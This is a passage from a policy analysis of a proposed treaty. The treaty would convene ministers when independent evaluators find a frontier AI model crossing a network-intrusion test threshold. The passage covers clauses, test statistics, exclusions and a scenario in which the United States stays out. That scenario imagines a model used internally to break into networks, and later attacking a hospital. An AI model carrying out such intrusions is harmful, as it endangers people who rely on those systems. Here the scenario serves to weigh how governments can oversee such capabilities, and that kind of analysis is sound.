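4. **Attendance.** Every party sends a minister within 21 days. The developer's home state brings the test results. A state outside the treaty may attend and speak if it has a frontier developer, but it may not vote.
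5. **Exclusions.** The meeting does not discuss any armed force's use of AI, and nobody may ask a developer for model weights.
6. **Powers.** The meeting may discuss, publish a summary and make recommendations by a two-thirds vote. It has no other powers, and nobody may infer any from its task. New powers require a protocol, which binds only the parties that accept it.
7. **End.** Each meeting lasts at most ten days. The treaty expires after five years, and states that want to continue must accept it again.

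The evaluators' appointment would be the most contested part of the treaty, because their votes trigger the meetings. Giving their job to governments would let a state vote against a meeting about its own company. The UN's panel would also be a poor choice, because it isn't allowed to run tests. Evaluators whom everyone has accepted beforehand are more likely to be obeyed, as South Africa's Constitutional Court was. The parties should also agree on the test before anyone knows whose model will cross its threshold, as IMCO's dispute over ship tonnage suggests.

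Using more test networks would reduce how often ministers travel because of a false alarm. Suppose a model's true success rate is 45%, just under the 50% threshold, and each test is independent. With 40 networks, it would succeed on at least half by luck about three times in ten. With 200, that falls to about one time in eleven. A larger test costs more to build. Developers would also eventually train on similar networks, so the evaluators would have to keep replacing the test networks with equally difficult ones.

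Clause 3 covers developers that avoid the threshold by refusing to test. Its penalty would be excessive if crossing the threshold led to a ban, but here it leads only to a meeting. Weak powers have an advantage in this case, because governments can accept a sensitive alarm if a false one takes up ten days of their time.

The military exclusion depends on who uses a system. Ministers could discuss a model's ability to break into networks, even if an army might want that ability, but they could not ask whether an army was using it. This avoids some of the trouble with the UN resolution, whose exclusion depends on purpose. But it leaves a serious gap, because a model that an army had trained for its own use would never come before the meeting.

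Clause 6 follows the principle that courts find it hardest to imply a power that the founders expressly ruled out, and it copies the consent rule of the IAEA's Additional Protocol. The parties could still cause drift by treating recommendations as binding, but the expiry date would at least force each government to decide whether it liked the result. Clause 7 requires states to accept the treaty again, which makes routine renewal harder than a simple vote would. It could also end a useful body because some parliaments were too busy to accept the treaty in time.

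### How the mandate fails if the leading state stays away

Suppose the 20 countries behind the Call join this treaty and the United States does not. An American company then trains a model that can break into 70% of the test networks, and uses it internally for several months before release.

The evaluators have no results for the model. Clause 3 does not help them, because it covers only developers in a party's territory and a treaty cannot create duties for an outsider. They could test the model once the company sold access to it, but the ministers would then meet late. The ministers would not meet at all if the public version refused to attack networks, even if the version inside the company did not refuse.

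A leak might persuade the evaluators to certify a crossing anyway. The ministers would then meet within 21 days, without the test results or anyone obliged to answer their questions. They could recommend a pause, but the company would have no legal duty to comply, and its government might advise it not to. Meanwhile, the treaty would work as intended for developers in member countries, such as Canada's Cohere. A Canadian model could face a ministerial meeting when a more capable American one did not, which would give Canada a reason to let the treaty expire after five years.

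The members could make access to their markets depend on the test, as Macron has suggested for the Paris principles. The European members would matter most, but the EU sets most of the rules for its market jointly, and France, Italy and Poland did not sign the Call. The Netherlands did sign it, and it is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that produce the most advanced chips. A Dutch threat to withhold those machines would be powerful in theory, but ASML relies on American components and the Dutch government relies on American military protection.

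The United States might still send an observer under clause 4, as it did to the Global Dialogue. The observer could explain what the company had found, and a meeting with no power to regulate should trouble Washington less than the institution the Call describes. But the other governments would learn only what the United States chose to tell them, and they could not check it independently. If the system later attacked a hospital in Nairobi, Kenya would still have to ask Washington what had happened, despite being a full party to a treaty on frontier AI.
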